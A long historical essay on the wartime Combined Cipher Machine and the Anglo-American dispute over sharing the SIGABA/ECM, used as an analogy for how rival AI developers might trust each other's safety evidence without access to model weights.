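# The Combined Cipher Machine as a precedent for sharing AI safety evidence without full access

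## Two secret machines, rival AI developers and the question that links them

The Combined Cipher Machine (CCM) was a cipher system that Britain and the United States used from November 1943 into the early years of NATO. The allies built it because they had to send each other secret messages, but the United States would not hand over its best cipher machine, the Electric Cipher Machine Mark II (ECM), which the US Army called SIGABA.

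William Friedman, an Army cryptologist who had helped to invent the ECM, recorded the history in *Background of Policy in Regard to Making SIGABA Available to the British* (1949), a memorandum since declassified by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Early in 1942 Colonel John Tiltman, of the British codebreaking organisation, came to Washington to discuss a system that both armies could use. The Americans were willing to discuss a strip cipher and a small field machine, the M-209, but the British thought both were unsuitable. Britain's own machine, Typex, was also unsuitable, because the British did not have enough for themselves and every American headquarters would have had to carry two large machines instead of one. The British therefore pressed for the ECM.

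In April 1942 American officers got verbal permission to show Tiltman the machine and explained its basic principles to him, although later accounts such as Crypto Museum's *Typex* state that the British never saw it. Explaining how a system works is disclosure. Washington continued to refuse release, which would have given the British the machines or their drawings to use themselves. The compromise was a set of adapters that let each country's machine run a common five-rotor cipher.

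Companies that build the most capable AI models now face a similar question about whether they can rely on safety evidence from a rival whose model they may not examine. This matters wherever one company's caution depends on another's. A developer that delays a release to fix a fault puts itself at a disadvantage if its competitors do not do the same, and it has little way to find out whether they do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a related danger between countries, where a lack of verified information about competitors' AI capabilities can contribute to an arms race.

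### How a rotor machine keeps a secret

A rotor is a disc with 26 electrical contacts on each face, one for each letter of the alphabet. Wires inside join each contact on one face to a contact on the other, so current going in at A might come out at H. Several rotors sit side by side on a spindle, and the current passes through each in turn, scrambling the letter again each time, before the machine prints a letter.

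If the rotors stood still, every E in a message would turn into the same letter, and a codebreaker could find it by counting which letters occur most often. The machine therefore turns one or more rotors with each keystroke, so the wires meet different contacts and E becomes a different letter. Three rotors with 26 positions each give 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 substitutions for any one arrangement of the rotors. Five give 11,881,376, the figure *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine* (Mucklow, 2015) quotes for both the ECM and the CCM.

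To read the message, the recipient needs a compatible machine with its rotors set up the same way. Sender and recipient have to agree which rotors to use, in what order, which way round and from what starting positions. These settings are the key, and they change regularly. The ECM's daily settings for a month fitted on one printed sheet, and each message began from its own starting position.

A rotor machine holds different kinds of secrets. The key lasts a day. The wiring of the rotors lasts longer, though its owner can replace it. In the last months of the war in Europe, the Americans wrongly suspected that someone had gained access to an ECM, so they made fifteen new rotors for each of their 10,060 machines. Changing the cryptographic principle, which is the way the rotors are arranged and made to move, requires building a different machine.

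A good cipher machine designer assumes that the enemy will eventually learn how the machine works. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a language teacher who wrote on military ciphers, argued in 1883 that a system's security should rest on an easily changed key and that the rest of the design should not need to be secret. Friedman pointed out that armies lose machines, and that in wartime there is no time to research, test, build and install a new one and retrain everybody after each loss. The ECM's designers therefore had to produce a machine whose capture would not endanger later messages. Friedman wrote in his memorandum that all the senior Army and Navy specialists believed an enemy who had an ECM but not the day's key could not read the traffic.

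Friedman knew from experience how a rotor machine could fail. In the 1920s the US Navy was buying rotor machines from the inventor Edward Hebern and asked Friedman to test their security. He received a set of enciphered messages and no information about the rotor wiring, but he was still able to read them. Keeping the wiring secret did not make the machine secure, because its rotors advanced in a regular pattern. Once Friedman could predict the movement, he could work out the rest piece by piece.

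### Typex and the ECM

In 1934 Wing Commander O. G. W. Lywood of the Royal Air Force (RAF) proposed the machine that became Typex, which would join the scrambling unit of Enigma, a German machine then on commercial sale, to parts from Creed teleprinters. A government committee rejected the idea, and the RAF went ahead alone (Erskine, 1997, *The Development of Typex*). Cheetham, in *Practical and Organisational Factors in the Development History of the Typex*, calls the result a near-copy of the commercial Enigma's scrambler with two fixed rotors added. Current ran through five rotors to a reflector, which sent it back through them by another path. Three rotors stepped during a message, while the other two stayed where the operator had set them. Notches on a rotor determined when its neighbour moved. Typex rotors had up to nine notches, while most Enigma rotors had one, so the Typex rotors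 moved less regularly. Production was slow, and only 2,300 machines were finished by the end of 1942.

The Germans captured a Typex during the retreat to Dunkirk in 1940, along with about two months of keys for one network, and they never broke the system. This is only weak support for Kerckhoffs's rule, because the captured machine had no rotors, so the Germans still didn't know the wiring. They also seem not to have tried very hard. Erich Huettenhain, a German cryptographer whom the Allies questioned after the war, said his side had made no great effort against Typex because it resembled Enigma, which they believed could not be solved.

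The ECM began as Friedman's attempt to fix the fault he had found in Hebern's machine. He first used a punched paper tape whose holes controlled when the rotors moved. His assistant Frank Rowlett, who hated making the tapes, proposed replacing them with a second set of rotors. Friedman resisted for months before agreeing. The Navy turned the idea into a working machine, which entered service in 1941. It had fifteen rotors in three banks of five. Crypto Museum's *SIGABA* describes them as cipher rotors and control rotors, with 26 contacts on each face, and smaller index rotors with ten contacts. Only the cipher rotors encipher the message, while the other ten rotors control how the cipher rotors move.

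When the operator presses a key, current for the letter runs through the cipher rotors to the printer, while four separate signals enter the control bank. Three of the control rotors turn like the wheels of an odometer, one at every keystroke, the next at every 26th and the last at every 676th, so the four signals come out in different places each time. Wires gather the 26 possible outputs into nine groups and feed them to the index rotors, which do not move during a message. From there the signals pass to five wires, one for each cipher rotor, and a rotor steps only if its wire is live. Between one and four cipher rotors move at each letter, in a pattern that depends on the cipher key.

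An enemy who had the machine and its rotors would still have faced about 2 × 10³² possible settings by Mucklow's count. That count assumes the enemy did not know which options the Americans left unused, so the true number was smaller. A large count is also weaker evidence of security than it looks, because codebreakers look for ways to avoid trying every setting. A method that George Lasry published in 2023 can break ECM messages in under a day on a good personal computer. Friedman had claimed only that the machine was secure against the methods of 1949, and his confidence was sound within that limit.

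### Models, weights and safety evidence

A frontier model is an AI model whose capabilities are at or near the leading edge. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so the threshold changes as the field advances. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), a law on large AI developers, instead counts a model as frontier if its training, including any later rounds, used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This definition is easier to check, at least for someone who can see the developer's records.

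Training a model consists largely of adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so most leading developers guard them closely. Some developers publish their weights, which lets rivals examine the model for as long as they like. The difficult case is the closed model, which outsiders can reach only through its developer's service.

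Safety evidence is any information that bears on whether a model is safe, such as test results, records of incidents and descriptions of safeguards. Developers sometimes assemble it into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for some use. The Californian law shows roughly how much of this evidence a competitor would ordinarily see. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk when it deploys a new frontier model, and must say how far outside evaluators took part, though it may redact trade secrets. Reports of serious incidents go to a state office within 15 days. The law exempts them from public-records requests, so competitors will see only anonymised annual totals, which are due to start in 2027. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of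 a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

A rival that wants more than the summary can test the model for itself. Output testing, also called black-box testing, means sending a model inputs and reading its replies without seeing what happens inside. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that developers often limit even invited outside evaluators to output testing, sometimes with access to the model's written-out reasoning, and tend to give them days when they could use weeks. A competitor with an ordinary customer account is worse off, because it can test only after release and the commercial product's safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do.

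Audited access lets an outside reviewer see some of what the developer keeps private, such as weights, training records or internal logs, or talk to the staff who made the decisions. Charnock and colleagues distinguish "grey-box" access, which reveals some of the model's internal workings, from "white-box" access, which reveals all of them and lets the reviewer retrain the model as an experiment. They also distinguish information about the model from access to it, since a reviewer who can inspect every weight may still not know which tests the company ran and dropped.

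Developers are trying out arrangements that reveal less than an audit does. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot in which the evaluator cannot see the weights of Google's Gemini model and Google cannot see the evaluator's questions, with cryptographic evidence that both have stayed private. An attested evaluation is a test that comes with hardware or mathematical proof of which model and which questions were used.

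### Interoperability and assurance

Interoperability is the ability of two systems to use each other's outputs. Assurance is justified confidence that a system has some stated property, such as being safe to deploy. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a similar definition for computer security. The word "justified" matters because people can be confident for poor reasons. Whether the CCM is a useful precedent for AI developers depends on the difference between interoperability and assurance.

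Before the CCM, the American and British navies shared a British system for the North Atlantic convoys, a code book whose number groups the operators disguised by adding further numbers. It was slow and unreliable, but each navy could read what the other sent. Some US Navy specialists doubted its security, and the British played the doubts down. Early in 1943, according to Friedman's memorandum, the US Navy obtained proof that the Germans had solved the system and were reading the convoy traffic, and that this was why they were sinking so many ships. The two navies had interoperability without good grounds for assurance, and they could not have learned this from the messages themselves, since a message deciphers just as well when the enemy is reading it too.

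Rival AI developers could probably achieve interoperability fairly easily by agreeing on a set of tests and a format, then sending each other the results. It would be harder to establish what those results justify the recipient in believing about the other company's model.

The comparison with the CCM is an argument by analogy, not an established doctrine in cryptography or AI governance. Some other analogies support giving outsiders access. Brundage and colleagues look to financial auditing, where an independent examiner reads confidential records and publishes a conclusion, and they mention that states have inspected one another's missile facilities. The wartime case also differs in a central respect, because the British lacked the ECM but had the CCM, which carried the shared messages, and could study it freely. A developer that accepts a rival's test results does not receive the model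 they describe.

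## How the adapters made one cipher system out of two machines

The CCM was nobody's first choice. Even the US Navy's cipher specialists, who would have to build it, wanted to give the British the ECM instead. The adapters went ahead because either a powerful opponent or a shortage of machines blocked each simpler arrangement.

### The options of 1942

The M-138-A strip cipher was a hand system. The operator slid paper strips, each carrying a scrambled alphabet, along channels in a board until the letters of the message lined up in one column, then copied out the letters in another. A Department of Defense (2022) catalogue of historic cipher equipment dates its invention to 1916 and its adoption for secure communications to 1935. The M-209 was a machine about the size of a lunch box that weighed 2.7 kilograms and needed no electricity, according to Crypto Museum. For each letter, the operator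 set a ring to that letter and turned a knob through a full revolution to print its substitute.

Friedman did not record why the British thought both unsuitable. Speed is one likely reason, since a busy headquarters could hardly have handled its traffic with either. Security may have been another, and later evidence suggests the worry would have been justified. According to Mucklow, the captured German cryptographer Huettenhain told the Allies that his side had read most of the American strip cipher. The evidence on the M-209 is less clear. Huettenhain said the Germans broke it only when an operator made a mistake, but Crypto Museum reports that by early 1943 it was assumed they could solve a message in under four hours. An army could accept that risk for an order that would be out of date by evening, but hardly for a landing plan.

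According to *The Combined Cipher machine* (Triantafyllopoulos, 2025), a history that draws on British, American and NATO archives, the Americans in turn rejected the British book ciphers, leaving the two big national machines as the only options.

Britain could not build enough Typexes even for itself. Erskine found that the manufacturer, Creed, waited almost two years for machine tools, and that the British Army in the Middle East had no Typexes for operational messages in 1941 and 1942. The British planned to make 2,452 in 1943 and expected to be 1,800 short that year and 4,000 short in 1944. The American experts also thought less of Typex than of their own machine, so they had little reason to help build more Typexes.

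The ECM had no such supply problem, and the Navy's specialists argued for releasing it. Friedman's memorandum lists two attempts. In an undated paper, probably from April 1942, the head of the Navy's cryptographic unit recommended releasing the ECM rather than building a third machine or an adapter. On 16 September the chief of the Navy's whole cryptologic organisation wrote that the policy of withholding it was "unsound and should be reversed without delay". His superiors disregarded both recommendations. By September, work on the adapters had been going on for months.

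### From agreement to service

In June 1942 the two countries agreed that the US Navy would design adapters for both machines. Ralph Erskine recounts this in his introduction to the wartime CCM papers on the history site CryptoCellar. He credits both designs to Donald Seiler, a US Navy engineer who ran the Navy's code and signal laboratory in Washington, and calls the Typex design "extremely ingenious". Seiler's own account, *U.S. Naval Code and Signal Laboratory* (Seiler, 1950), lists the CCM, the Typex adapter and the basic design of the ECM among the laboratory's achievements. Seiler was writing about his own work, but he checked the list against the files and with two officers who had followed the laboratory since its founding.

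One laboratory did all this work, which matters for the comparison with AI. Fitting a common cipher to two machines required detailed knowledge of both. Seiler's staff had that knowledge because they had helped create the ECM and the British had not kept Typex secret from the Americans. No British engineer had comparable access to the ECM, but none needed it, because the Americans adapted both machines. Two rival AI developers have no such shared laboratory unless they appoint one.

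A prototype was ready for the British to see by October 1942, and the Anglo-American Combined Communications Board approved the system that month. Production started in December. The agreement, prototype and approval all date from 1942, and the NSA did not exist until 1952, so Crypto Museum's *Combined Cipher Machine* is wrong to date the start of the effort to 1943 and credit it to the NSA.

Seiler finished the design quickly, but production took much longer. The first self-contained CCMs arrived in May 1943 and the first Typex adapters in July, by Triantafyllopoulos's account. By 1 November about 250 British and Canadian ships had the CCM, enough to introduce it in the North Atlantic, where the two navies had been sharing a British book cipher. At the end of the year they extended the CCM to other waters for limited use. In April 1944 it became operational with all five British and American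 armed services, almost two years after the agreement.

Much of the labour went into rotors. By the end of 1943 Britain had received some 114,000 of them, along with 2,200 Typex adapters, while the British and Canadians together had about 500 self-contained CCMs. That is roughly forty rotors for each adapter or machine, enough for four full sets of ten. According to Mucklow, the women who wired rotors for the US Navy averaged fourteen a day in 1943. At that rate, the British consignment would have taken one person more than 8,000 days to wire.

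The sources disagree about what kind of rotor this was. Mucklow writes that all forms of the CCM used rotors configured for Typex, while Crypto Museum says they used the ECM's cipher rotors. An internal NSA history of communications security supports Crypto Museum on the basic rotor, listing the same American one, three and a half inches across and six ounces in weight, for both the ECM and the self-contained CCM. The CCM's rotors also had notches to control movement, as Typex's did, which may be what Mucklow meant.

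### Three forms of the CCM

The US Navy numbered its cipher equipment, and the CCM had three numbers because the Navy produced it in three forms.

The CSP 1600 was a conversion of the ECM. All fifteen of the ECM's rotors sat in a removable basket on top of the machine. To convert it, the operator replaced that basket with one that held five rotors. The keyboard, motor and printer stayed as they were, and the operator could put the old basket back to return to American traffic.

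The CSP 1700 was built as a CCM. Its makers used the ECM's chassis but left out the contacts and wiring for the other ten rotors, so nobody could turn it into an ECM simply by changing the basket. A British ship could use one without having a Typex. This was probably a large part of its value in 1943, since an adapter was useless without a machine to fit it to, and the Royal Navy had comparatively few Typexes apart from those it used as CCMs. Handing over machines built on the ECM's chassis also affected how much the British could learn about the ECM.

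The CSP 1800, the adapter for Typex, was a separate basket of five rotors that sat on top of the British machine. Typex's main shaft drove the basket. Typex's own rotors stayed inside, but the current bypassed them. The operator still typed on the Typex keyboard and read the result from its printers, and could use the machine as an ordinary Typex for messages to British recipients.

Many accounts call this last form the Typex Mark 23 and describe it as a modified Mark 22. The name is doubtful for the war years because Cheetham dates the Mark 22 to 1948. The wartime adapters probably went onto the Mark II, the common model at the time.

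*The Combined Cipher Machine (CCM)* (Weierud, 2025) describes the CCM as physically two machines, a Typex with an adapter and an ECM with a different rotor basket. They were cryptographically the same, so a British operator who received a CCM message could not have told from the text whether the sender had used a converted ECM, a converted Typex or a CSP 1700.

### A third cipher that both sides held

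The adapters made both machines produce a third cipher; they did not translate between the ECM's cipher and Typex's. When an American operator changed the ECM's basket, or a British operator switched Typex to its attachment, the machine stopped producing its own cipher and produced the third one. Each side had every part of that cipher, including the rotors, the rule for moving them and the key.

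Translation was possible, and the allies did something close to it for some messages. When Churchill wrote to Roosevelt, Mucklow writes, Downing Street sent the text to the American embassy in London, which enciphered it on an ECM and sent it to Washington. This let the two leaders communicate without giving the British an ECM, but Churchill had to give his messages to the embassy staff and depend on a machine his own experts could not take apart and test.

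With the CCM, the British did not have to rely on American assurances about the ECM or the CCM to judge the security of a shared message. A hidden weakness in the ECM would not have made CCM traffic less safe, because none of it passed through the ECM's rotors. The British also had the equipment to look for weaknesses in the CCM themselves.

An AI company that receives a rival's safety results is more like Churchill at the embassy than like a ship with a CCM. The closest equivalent to the CCM would be a test suite that both companies have and can inspect, but even then only one of them would have the model.

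### One message from keystroke to decipherment

Suppose an American destroyer with a converted ECM is sending a British escort with a converted Typex a message that begins with the word CONVOY. The letters in this example are invented, but the steps follow the 1944 procedure as Triantafyllopoulos describes it.

Both ships hold the same key list, and the American operator follows it to fit the day's rotors in the five-rotor basket. The list also gives an initial alignment, the letter to which each rotor is first turned. Combined traffic has two alignments, A and B, and the list shows which to use for each level of secrecy.

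If every message started from the same alignment, a codebreaker could stack the day's messages on top of one another and compare them. The operator therefore picks five letters at random, say KRBTM, to serve as the starting position for this message alone. The recipient will need them too, so the operator first enciphers them at the initial alignment, and the machine prints, say, WDQFA. (Triantafyllopoulos calls this group the "wheel order", but five random letters make more sense as starting positions, one for each rotor, and that is how a similar group worked in the procedure of 1952.)

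The operator turns the rotors to KRBTM and types C. Current enters the bank of rotors at the contact for C, follows the wiring through all five and comes out at, say, Q. The printer puts Q on a strip of paper. The middle rotor turns, perhaps with some of the others, so the next letter, O, takes a different path. When the whole text has been enciphered, a radio operator sends it in groups of five letters. The radio operator first sends a group that identifies the network, so that the recipient knows which key list to use, and then WDQFA. Both groups are repeated at the end in case interference made them unreadable the first time.

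On the escort, the British operator reads the network group, finds the key list and fits the same rotors in the attachment on top of the Typex. With the rotors at the initial alignment, the operator deciphers WDQFA to KRBTM, then turns the rotors to those letters and types the message as received. The Q sends current through the same wiring in the opposite direction, and it comes out at C. The rotors then move as they did on the destroyer, and the next letter comes out as O.

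The two machines stay in step because their rotors move according to how many letters the operator has typed, not which ones. If static changes a letter, the British operator gets one wrong letter and can still read the rest of the word. A missing letter does more harm because it leaves the rotors on the escort one step behind, and everything after it is nonsense until the operator finds the gap and corrects for it. Cheetham describes the same problem in an experimental Typex that worked directly over a radio link, where each letter lost to interference put the two ends out of step.

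A Typex operator would have noticed that the CCM, unlike an ordinary Typex, needed separate settings for enciphering and deciphering. An ordinary Typex has a reflector, so if it turns C into Q, it also turns Q into C at the same setting, and the operator can encipher and decipher in the same way. But the reflector also prevents any letter from being enciphered as itself. A codebreaker who suspects that a message contains the word CONVOY can try the word at each position in the cipher text and rule out every position where a letter would match itself. The CCM had no reflector, so C could come out as C, and this method no longer worked. American analysts who evaluated the CCM in July 1944 counted this among its strengths.

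### How the rotors moved

The CCM had five rotor positions, numbered 1 to 5 from one end to the other. The middle rotor, number 3, moved at every letter. Its notches determined when rotors 2 and 4 moved. Notches on rotor 2 determined when rotor 1 moved, and notches on rotor 4 determined when rotor 5 moved.

| Rotor | What makes it move |
|---|---|
| 1 | Notches on rotor 2 |
| 2 | Notches on rotor 3 |
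| 3 | Every letter typed |
| 4 | Notches on rotor 3 |
| 5 | Notches on rotor 4 |

Rotor motion spread outwards from the centre, and the end rotors moved at irregular intervals. This scheme was much simpler than the ECM's because the five rotors controlled one another's movement instead of being driven by ten others. Each rotor's notches were fixed when it was made, so the choice of rotors also determined the pattern of movement. With some choices, all five rotors returned to their starting positions dangerously soon.

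The choice itself was large. Each machine came with ten rotors, of which five were in use at a time. There were ten candidates for position 1, nine for position 2, and so on:

10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 arrangements.

The operator could also put each rotor in either way round, and a reversed rotor gave the current a different path. With two options for each of five rotors, that multiplies the total by 2⁵, or 32:

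30,240 × 32 = 967,680 wheel orders.

Triantafyllopoulos gives this figure too. Mucklow's booklet for the NSA gives 9,667,680 for a set of ten reversible rotors, almost ten times as many. No way of filling five places from ten reversible rotors produces that number, and it differs from the other figure only in having an extra digit, a 6, so the most likely explanation is a typing error.

Each wheel order allows 11,881,376 starting positions, for a total of about 1.15 × 10¹³ settings. An enemy who captured a CCM with its rotors and tried one setting a second would need more than 360,000 years to get through them all. The ECM had 2 × 10³² settings, which gives a rough idea of how much weaker the shared cipher was than the one the Americans kept for themselves.

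The CCM was not obviously stronger than Typex in its number of wheel orders. Erskine calculated that the portable Typex Mark VI, with fourteen reversible rotor inserts, had 7,687,680 wheel orders, nearly eight times the CCM's number. Both machines could be strengthened by adding rotors to the set, which did not require a new machine. When NATO's CCMs changed over to twenty rotors in 1952, the number of wheel orders rose to 59,535,360.

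### How many the allies made

The surviving production figures come in two versions.

| Form | Mucklow | Seiler |
|---|---|---|
| CSP 1600, basket for the ECM | 3,500 | 6,500 |
| CSP 1700, self-contained CCM | 631 | 2,000 |
| CSP 1800, attachment for Typex | 4,500 | No figure |

Mucklow's numbers add up to 8,631, the total that Triantafyllopoulos treats as a minimum. Seiler's two, together with 4,500 Typex attachments, would make 13,000.

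For the CSP 1700, Seiler's higher figure is probably better than Mucklow's 631. By the end of 1943, when the CCM had been in general naval use for only two months, the British and Canadians had about 500 of these machines and the US Navy about 100, so 631 looks more like a count from around that time than a final total. Mucklow says that cost kept the number down, which may have been true when somebody first compiled the figure. Seiler was writing after his laboratory had closed, and his list covers the whole time it operated. The NSA's internal history also gives about 2,000 for the CSP 1700 and its relatives, although its author may have taken the number from Seiler. Some of the growth may have come after the war, when the US Army bought 600 of its own version, the SIGROD.

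We have less evidence for the number of CSP 1600s. The US Navy had distributed 1,525 of them in the Atlantic by the end of 1943 and was about to start on the Pacific, and the Army still had to be supplied. Mucklow also writes that nearly all American military communications centres could handle combined traffic by the end of the war. There were 10,060 ECMs, so 3,500 baskets would have converted about a third of them and 6,500 about two thirds. The larger number fits Mucklow's description better, but this is weak evidence because a centre with several ECMs needed only one basket to handle combined traffic.

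Whichever totals are right, several thousand machines in two countries' forces came to depend on common sets of rotors, and a loss by one army could expose the other. In February 1945 thieves in Colmar, in eastern France, stole an American division's truck with an ECM and a CCM basket on board. The theft led the Americans to replace the rotors in every ECM, but they had made no reserve set for the CCM. They suspended CCM traffic at first, but the fighting forces had no other rotors for it and went back to using the suspect ones. The missing equipment turned up in a river in March, while workers were still wiring replacement rotors. The workers had made 17,840 of them by August.

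## What the Americans withheld and what the British knew

The Americans withheld a good deal about the ECM from the British for years, but they did disclose its principle. Triantafyllopoulos, in *The Combined Cipher machine*, quotes an American memorandum of 1949 in which the British state that the Americans disclosed it to them in 1942. This contradicts the usual account, in which the CCM let the Americans work with the British while keeping everything about the ECM to themselves. Mucklow writes that the Americans shared neither its principles nor its details, and Triantafyllopoulos himself says, long before he quotes the memorandum, that they refused to divulge how it worked.

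### What Colonel Tiltman saw

American policy before the Pacific war was as strict as the usual account suggests. *Proposed Exchange Basis with the British*, an undated Army draft, treats Britain as still at peace with Japan, so it must come from before December 1941. Its terms barred the Army from even telling the British that the ECM existed. A marginal note records that Laurance Safford, a Navy cryptologist, agreed. The draft also proposed swapping codebreaking material item for item, so the Army was willing to share other secrets with the British.

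The ban did not last long. On 25 April 1942, officers of both services received verbal authority to show Tiltman the machine. They demonstrated it at the Navy Department and explained its basic cryptographic principles. In return, Tiltman demonstrated Typex to the Army's representative, who had never seen one. This account comes from Friedman's memorandum. Friedman does not give the date or length of the American demonstration, or say whether Tiltman took notes.

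The principle that some rotors can control how others move takes a minute to explain to a professional codebreaker, so Tiltman would hardly have needed notes for it. The details, such as which of the control rotors' 26 outputs feed which of the nine groups, are harder to remember. An expert who had seen the ECM once would know what kind of machine to build, but would still have to design it.

Bullock (1942), a colonel in the Army Signal Corps, wrote on 22 May that the Navy was working on an attachment to let the ECM handle Typex messages. The plan at that stage was apparently for the ECM to imitate Typex, and the common third cipher came later. Bullock liked the idea because the Americans could use the ECM without the attachment for their own traffic and so keep their own security. The adapters let the Americans keep the machine, and the cipher it produced, for themselves. They cannot have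 been a way of hiding the principle from the British, since American officers already had authority to explain it to them.

### How far to trust Friedman

Friedman wrote more than seven years later, on 22 September 1949, for an Army general, while the services were deciding how to answer a British request for the ECM. He wanted them to release it. That gave him a reason to overstate British knowledge, because a release would give away less if the British already knew a lot. He may also have had a personal interest, because he had helped to draft the ECM's patent. *Replacement of the CCM* (1949), a note from his office dated two days earlier, discusses the patent questions that a release would raise, including how to lift a secrecy order on an application.

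Friedman was careful to separate what he could document from what he remembered. In July 1942 Roosevelt asked General Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to look into a complaint from Churchill. The memorandum (The White House, 1942) says only that the two navies' cipher experts were in close touch and the two armies' experts were not. Friedman was sure that the real subject was the ECM but admitted he had no documents to prove it, so this part of his account is an informed guess. "Cipher experts" could equally mean codebreakers, and the general who answered for the Army read it that way.

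His evidence for the Tiltman demonstration is better. He attached a paper from the time and cites a handwritten note at its foot recording the authorization. His wording ("apparently the effort to gain at least a look at the machine was successful") suggests that he was working from the papers rather than from memory.

An opponent of release also supports him. The Armed Forces Security Agency's *Replacement of the "Combined Cipher Machine" (CCM)* (1949), a memorandum of 12 December from Rear Admiral Earl Stone, head of the NSA's predecessor, records the British as saying that the Americans had disclosed the wartime ECM to them in 1942 and that a limited number of their people had seen it. Stone did not dispute either point, though he wanted to go on refusing the British and would have had a stronger case if they knew nothing. Since men on both sides of the argument accepted the disclosure,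 there is little reason to doubt it.

### Principle, engineering, machines and keys

The term "ECM" covers several things that a government can withhold separately: the principle, the engineering, the machines, and the keys and rotors. The engineering consists of the drawings and know-how that turn the principle into a machine that works every day on a ship.

| What the Americans could withhold | What the British had | When |
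|---|---|---|
| Principle | An explanation and demonstration; later, a correct account in their own words | 1942; 1947 |
| Engineering | The ECM's chassis, in the form of the CSP 1700, but no blueprint of the ECM | From 1943 |
| Machines | No ECMs of their own, only ones in American custody | From 1942 |
| Keys and rotors for American traffic | None on record | Never |

*Army-Navy Joint Policy Concerning Distribution and Disclosure of Cryptographic Design* (Redman and Bullock, 1942) set rules for ECMs on 26 June, two months after permission was given to show one to Tiltman. No ECM could go ashore in foreign territory unless enough armed Americans were there to guard it. An ally could have the use of one only if an American liaison officer and communications group came with it, and the officer had to prevent anyone except authorised American personnel from seeing it in operation. Wiring diagrams,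 keys and operating instructions were for American forces and for citizens who needed them. Either service could depart from the policy if it told the other, but both had to agree to change it.

In 1944, when doubts about the CCM led the British to press for the ECM again, the Americans tightened their restrictions further. They allowed an ECM aboard a British ship or in a British headquarters only in the custody of an American team.

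According to Friedman, the Americans observed these regulations carefully but failed at least once, when the British had a good opportunity to study an ECM in detail, with complete instructions beside it. He thought there may have been several other lapses, which would be difficult to document. A document with full details and drawings of the machine also went missing in Burma, and nobody recovered it. There is no evidence that the British found the document or studied the ECM when they had the chance. Because of these lapses, the Americans could not be certain how much the British knew about the machine.

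The Americans deliberately handed over hundreds of CSP 1700s, which were self-contained CCMs built on an ECM chassis. Friedman wrote that anyone who knew the ECM's principles and had a CSP 1700 could build an ECM "easily enough". Stone disagreed, writing that the British had privately told the Americans that they had no blueprint, and that although they could probably build something resembling an ECM, it would take them many years, since the Americans had needed about thirty.

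Both men were probably exaggerating. The CSP 1700 would have shown a British engineer how the Navy built the keyboard, the printer and the moving parts for five rotors. It lacked the connections for the other ten rotors, which gave the ECM most of its strength. Stone's thirty years must go back to the early work on Hebern's machines, and so include the years Friedman and Rowlett spent finding a principle the British now had.

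Better evidence came in April 1950, when the British sent Washington drawings of a machine they planned to build, and the Armed Forces Security Agency Council (AFSAC) had them studied. AFSAC's *Replacement of the Present Combined Cipher Machine* (1950) reports that the design used the ECM's basic principles but applied them in significantly different ways, and that the British apparently did not know many of the American details. But the British chose what to include in the drawings, and they had good reason not to submit a copy of the ECM.

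AFSAC also judged that the British machine would be secure enough for the highest-level messages. The British could therefore design a strong machine without the American details, but they needed those details to make it work with an ECM. By 1950 the British had long known the idea that made the ECM strong, and the Americans were protecting the details needed to build a compatible machine.

### The British ask for what they already know

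By 1947 neither ally thought the CCM secure enough for another war. On 23 January the American services agreed to leave the ECM out of their first meeting with the British about the problem. Five days later the British envoy, Captain Wilson, brought up the ECM. According to Friedman, Wilson said the British knew its principles and would like to use them in a new common machine. During that spring's talks the British explained the principles correctly and admitted they had already built them into their own radioteletype cipher machine. Friedman does not say how the British had learned the principles. Tiltman is the obvious source, though a lapse in custody may have helped, and the British could conceivably have worked out some of the principles themselves.

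Wilson had a wholly new British idea to offer if the Americans insisted on withholding the ECM, but he would not describe it yet. The meeting adjourned so that the Americans could confer. The Army now wanted to let the British have the ECM, but the Navy's director of communications firmly opposed this. Wilson happened to be in the building during one of these arguments, so the officers asked him to explain the new idea without conditions, and he agreed. On 21 February the British presented their idea, a machine called the RM 26. The Americans decided on the 25th that it was impractical and rejected it in writing on the 28th.

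The British had disclosed a new principle and received nothing in return. But the American engineers were right about the RM 26, and the British themselves had abandoned it by early 1949.

Each service had by then moved away from its wartime position. Friedman recalled that in 1942 the Army had resisted release much more strongly than the Navy, whose cipher specialists twice recommended it. In the same memorandum, he wrote that the Navy had "consistently" opposed disclosure. These statements can both be true if the second refers to the admirals, who overruled their specialists in 1942 and were still refusing in 1949. By his account, the Army changed its mind because the British showed at the 1947 conferences that they already knew the principle, which left little point in withholding it.

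The Army still gave way, on the Navy's assurance that it could improve the CCM. Almost two years of experiments produced the BCM, a CCM in which two of the five rotors stepped backwards and the stepping order was different. The Army thought this added too little security to satisfy the British. It also thought offering the BCM would be awkward, because that would show the British backward stepping. The Navy had put this feature into the CSP 2900, its improved ECM, partly to have something the British did not know about.

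In July 1949 the British chiefs of staff asked again, in a paper that survives as an appendix to *Replacement of the Present Combined Cipher Machine* (1949), a draft that a joint American panel on cipher security prepared on 12 September. The chiefs had decided to replace Typex as soon as possible, and because the Royal Navy's smaller ships had room for only one machine, the new one had to carry both British and Anglo-American messages. They proposed a full exchange of cryptographic principles. If the Americans refused, they asked for the ECM's principles and details so that they could build them into the new British machine. They said they needed an answer soon, because their design might otherwise become too advanced to adapt.

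The British already knew the principles but lacked detail and permission. Friedman thought permission mattered a good deal. He reasoned that the British could have built ECMs in secret, but they couldn't have used them to communicate with the Americans, and they would eventually have had to admit what they had done. He thought they had foreseen this embarrassment and wanted to make their knowledge legitimate.

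### The reasons for refusing

The panel rejected the full exchange but wanted to accept the request for the ECM. It reasoned that no government could be certain that a former ally would never be overrun by an enemy or become one itself. Even in those cases, the panel thought the main danger was to American codebreaking rather than to American messages. A country that learned how to build good cipher machines would build them, and American codebreakers would no longer be able to read its messages.

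AFSAC found that this argument did not help in choosing between the machines, because the United States would be unable, for all practical purposes, to break either the new British design or the American alternative if a foreign country used it. Refusing to share the ECM did nothing to keep British traffic readable, since the American alternative was just as strong.

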